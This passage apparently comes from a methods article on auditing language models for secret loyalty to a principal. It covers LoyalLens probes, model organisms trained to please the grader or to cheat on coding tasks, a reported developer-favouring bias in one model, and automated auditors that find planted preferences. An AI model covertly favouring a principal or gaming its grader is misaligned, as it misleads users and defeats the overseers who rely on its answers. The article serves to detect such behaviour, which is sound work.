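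A blinded judge may still identify a company from a description of its products or headquarters. Blinding also leaves the tone of an answer unchanged, so it would not fix the error of the invented judge, which reacted to warm tone. To correct that error, the auditor needs people who don't know the name or the model to label a random sample from each cell by hand, including answers that the judge did not flag. Lamerton and Roger's check of ten positive verdicts found false alarms, but checking only positive verdicts can't show how many cases the judge missed.

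An error rate estimated from hand labels is also subject to chance. If people confirm that 100 of the invented answers about Arden are neutral, and the judge had flagged 25 of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 17% to 34%. Any correction based on that rate carries the same uncertainty. People can also mistake warmth for favouritism, so the auditor should define favouritism in writing and have two people label the same answers to see how often they agree.

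### Liking a principal and acting for it

A model that names Arden more often may only have a general liking for Arden, whereas a secretly loyal model advances its principal's interests. The auditor can separate the two by varying how much the principal stands to gain.

LoyalLens, a set of tools that 2vane built at a 2026 hackathon, does this with a simple equation. The work has had no peer review. It presents the model with decisions between two options and fits:

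y = α + β·m + γ·c

y measures how strongly the model leans towards the option that favours the principal, based on the log-probabilities of the two answers, and m is what the principal has at stake. α is the favour that remains when nothing is at stake, and β is how much the favour grows as the stakes rise. LoyalLens's documentation doesn't define c, but the method's name, the Principal Exchange Rate, suggests that it is what is given up to favour the principal.

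Two invented models show why the stakes have to vary. The values of y below assume that c is zero.

| Stakes for Arden (m) | General favour only: α = 0.8, β = 0 | Response to stakes only: α = 0, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A test in which every decision had stakes of 2 could not distinguish them.

2vane compared a loyal model with its matched control and found the first pattern, which the documentation calls "valence-not-reason". Training made the model favour the principal in general but did not make its choices depend on what the principal stood to gain. This appeared in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The documentation's summary gives no coefficients or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much dependence on the principal's gain the test could have missed.

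Models this small may also be insensitive to what anyone stands to gain or lose. The auditor can check by varying what the user or a control company stands to gain. If the answers still don't change, a β of zero doesn't show whether the model is loyal. The models in So and Imas's study passed a similar check, since their recommendations changed depending on who would receive the bonus.

General favour can still do harm, as with the first invented model, which would send Arden extra contracts every day. But we have no reason to expect from its results that it would do more when Arden needs help, such as concealing a defect that threatens a large contract.

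LoyalLens also includes a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether they come from the loyal model or the control. 2vane reports an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random example from the loyal model higher than a random example from the control, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.00.

Perfect separation does not by itself show loyalty. Any two fine-tuning runs leave somewhat different weights, and a classifier using thousands of activations may be able to separate two models that both lack a loyalty. 2vane responds to this objection by arguing that only the 120 or so answer tokens on which the training data differ can explain the separation. If the rest of the training was identical, those tokens did cause the difference, but they could have done so by changing how often the model uses certain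 words or how confident its answers are, without creating a loyalty.

The separation held even on prompts that never mention the principal, where the model has no opportunity to favour it. This suggests that the probe may detect traces of training unrelated to favouritism, though it would still be useful for recognising a known training run. A stricter test would be to train two controls whose 120 tokens favour suppliers picked at random. If a probe separates those perfectly too, an AUROC of 1.00 is no evidence of loyalty. The probe also did not transfer from one principal to another, so 2vane claims to detect only loyalty to a particular principal.

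### Stated preferences and actual choices

A model's general liking for something can affect its choices even when the user asks it to ignore that liking. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, using five wordings with four answers each. In new conversations, they gave the models 10,000 pairings of these activities and asked them to choose one from each pair completely at random for a group of friends.

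When GPT-5.5 had no tools, the correlation between its ratings of activities and how often it picked each one was 0.82. A tool that returned the current time to the microsecond reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model used the tool every time, but often decided what the digits meant only after seeing them. A coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, reduced it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed a correlation at lower reasoning effort but none at maximum effort.

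A stated preference can predict choices well in one model and setting and not at all in another, so an auditor who asks a model which supplier it prefers still has to test what it does. The experiment also does not show why the models chose as they did, because the preference ratings might reflect what is best for the user. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings for user welfare, and the preference ratings usually predicted the choices better. However, the two sets of ratings were highly correlated, and the researchers could not rule out the user-welfare explanation.

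Another test in the same study is closer to acting for a principal. A user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. That answer could bring Anthropic an investor. But the test changed only the company, not how much it stood to gain, so it can't separate α from β. The study found no such bias in GPT models and a slight bias against Google in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so models don't always favour their developers.

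### What a planted preference can validate

An auditor can check the whole procedure on a model organism. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of whether models try to please the grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training.

They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about coding style. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred feature f, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, and the user preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses f, the measure is:

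gap = log-odds of R (grader prefers f) - log-odds of R (user prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The model's habit of using f cancels out, much as position bias does when the options swap places.

The test was checked on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for all three. For instance, the version trained to please the grader used the compact style 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it than when the user did. Across four sets of tasks, the main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of them.

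Højmark and colleagues attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader. Training had shifted the organism towards users, as intended, but on those tasks the planted preference was visible only after subtracting the original model's score.

Model organisms also exposed a flaw in an earlier version of the test, which gave the model only one party's preference at a time. Behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The organisms' reasoning showed that they were inferring one party's preference from another's. For example, when the organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred a style, it inferred that the leadership would want the same. If the researchers hadn't known the right answer in advance, they could easily have mistaken the similar changes for a real finding.

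Recovering a planted preference proves that the procedure can detect a preference of that kind and strength in that model, but not that it would detect one that arose in another way. Højmark and colleagues warn that their model organisms learned from little data and probably picked up surface-level patterns. The researchers also had to revise their method many times, and a test adjusted until it finds the planted preferences may do worse on new ones.

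Model organisms made by another group are a better check. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. This matched Redwood's impression that the first model had a stronger tendency to please its grader.

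Planted preferences also can't show how often a test raises false alarms. Suppose a test detects 90% of loyal models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 50 is loyal, then out of 1,000 models the test will flag 18 loyal ones and 98 clean ones, so only about 16% of the flagged models will be loyal.

Chupilkin's list experiment used a placebo to test whether a longer list alone could cause a false alarm, replacing the sensitive statement with "The Sun rises in the West". The count did not change detectably in any of the three models, so the extra length doesn't raise it. But a model that counts true statements would also pass this test, so the placebo can't show how models treat an arguable opinion in a list of facts. Adding an uncontroversial opinion would test that, and adding a true statement would show whether the count rises by one, as it should.

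A placebo for a loyalty test should match the real question in everything except the suspected loyalty. In the example of the invented suppliers, an obviously false statement about Arden would be a poor placebo. The favourable statement from the real question, with Cole's name in place of Arden's, would be better, provided that no loyalty to Arden has spread to Cole.

### What a null result means

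Averaging can also hide a loyalty. If a preference appears only under some conditions, its average effect is its size under those conditions multiplied by the share of prompts that meet them. For example, a 20-point preference on a tenth of the prompts averages 2 points, which would take about 19,600 answers per cell to detect. If a model favours a principal by 20 points in half the prompts and disfavours it by 20 in the other half, the average is zero.

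Reporting results separately for each topic, template and setting can reveal such patterns. Kaplan's medical model, for example, showed a large effect only with reasoning off. But this works only for conditions the test includes, and splitting the data leaves fewer answers in each group and more comparisons to correct for.

A null result can have other causes too. Betley and colleagues point out that a model may give unbiased answers because its values don't influence them or because it doesn't value one outcome over the other. Højmark and colleagues say that on a new model, they could not tell a real absence of reward-seeking from the effect of poorly chosen training documents. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), the study of nine models and 18 dilemmas, also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose between café names, colour pairings and melodies. The model's extremity index was 0.03,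 which could mean indifference or a position-lock.

The auditor can narrow these possibilities by running the same test on a model organism with a preference of the size that matters. Suppose the test detects that preference but gives an estimate of zero for the suspect model, with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% interval then runs from about -4 to 4 points. The auditor can conclude that any average preference for Arden is probably smaller than 4 points on similar prompts under the same settings, though a wide interval would support a much weaker conclusion.

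The number of different prompts limits how rare a behaviour a test can detect. If 1% of real requests bring out an obvious preference, a random sample of 300 requests will contain none of them about 5% of the time. Finding no preference in 300 requests is therefore evidence that fewer than about 1% of real requests bring one out, but only if the sample represents how people use the model.

A trained preference is much easier to detect when the tester knows what to ask. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, trained one version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer owls and another to prefer Fanta. Both models rarely mentioned these preferences on unrelated topics. The researchers asked each model 50 questions about the relevant topic, such as its favourite animal. They also had two automated auditors search for a preference without knowing the topic, each running 30 sessions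 per model.

| Planted preference | Answers naming it when asked about the topic | Sessions in which Petri found it | Sessions in which AuditBench Investigator found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 94% | 37% | 13% |
| Fanta | 50% | 33% | 17% |

To strengthen the signal, Talaei and colleagues trained a very small add-on to make the base model imitate the suspect model on unrelated prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it tended to keep the strongest consistent one. With the add-on, Petri detected the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them.

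A wider search also produces more false alarms. In about 25% of sessions on both models with planted biases, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it was the only bias reported. If sessions were independent, a rule that flagged a model after any positive session would almost certainly flag it within 30 sessions, so Talaei and colleagues instead count the sessions in which the auditor reports the same preference.

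That rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because a false conclusion that recurs in a quarter of sessions is about as frequent as some of the correct ones. Petri was also told that the model had a hidden preference, which may have encouraged it to report one. Talaei and colleagues report no audit of an unmodified model, so it remains unclear whether the nuclear-energy finding reflects a tilt already present before modification or the auditor's expectations. They also didn't apply their add-on to a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which would show whether the add-on can make a harmless side effect of training look like loyalty.
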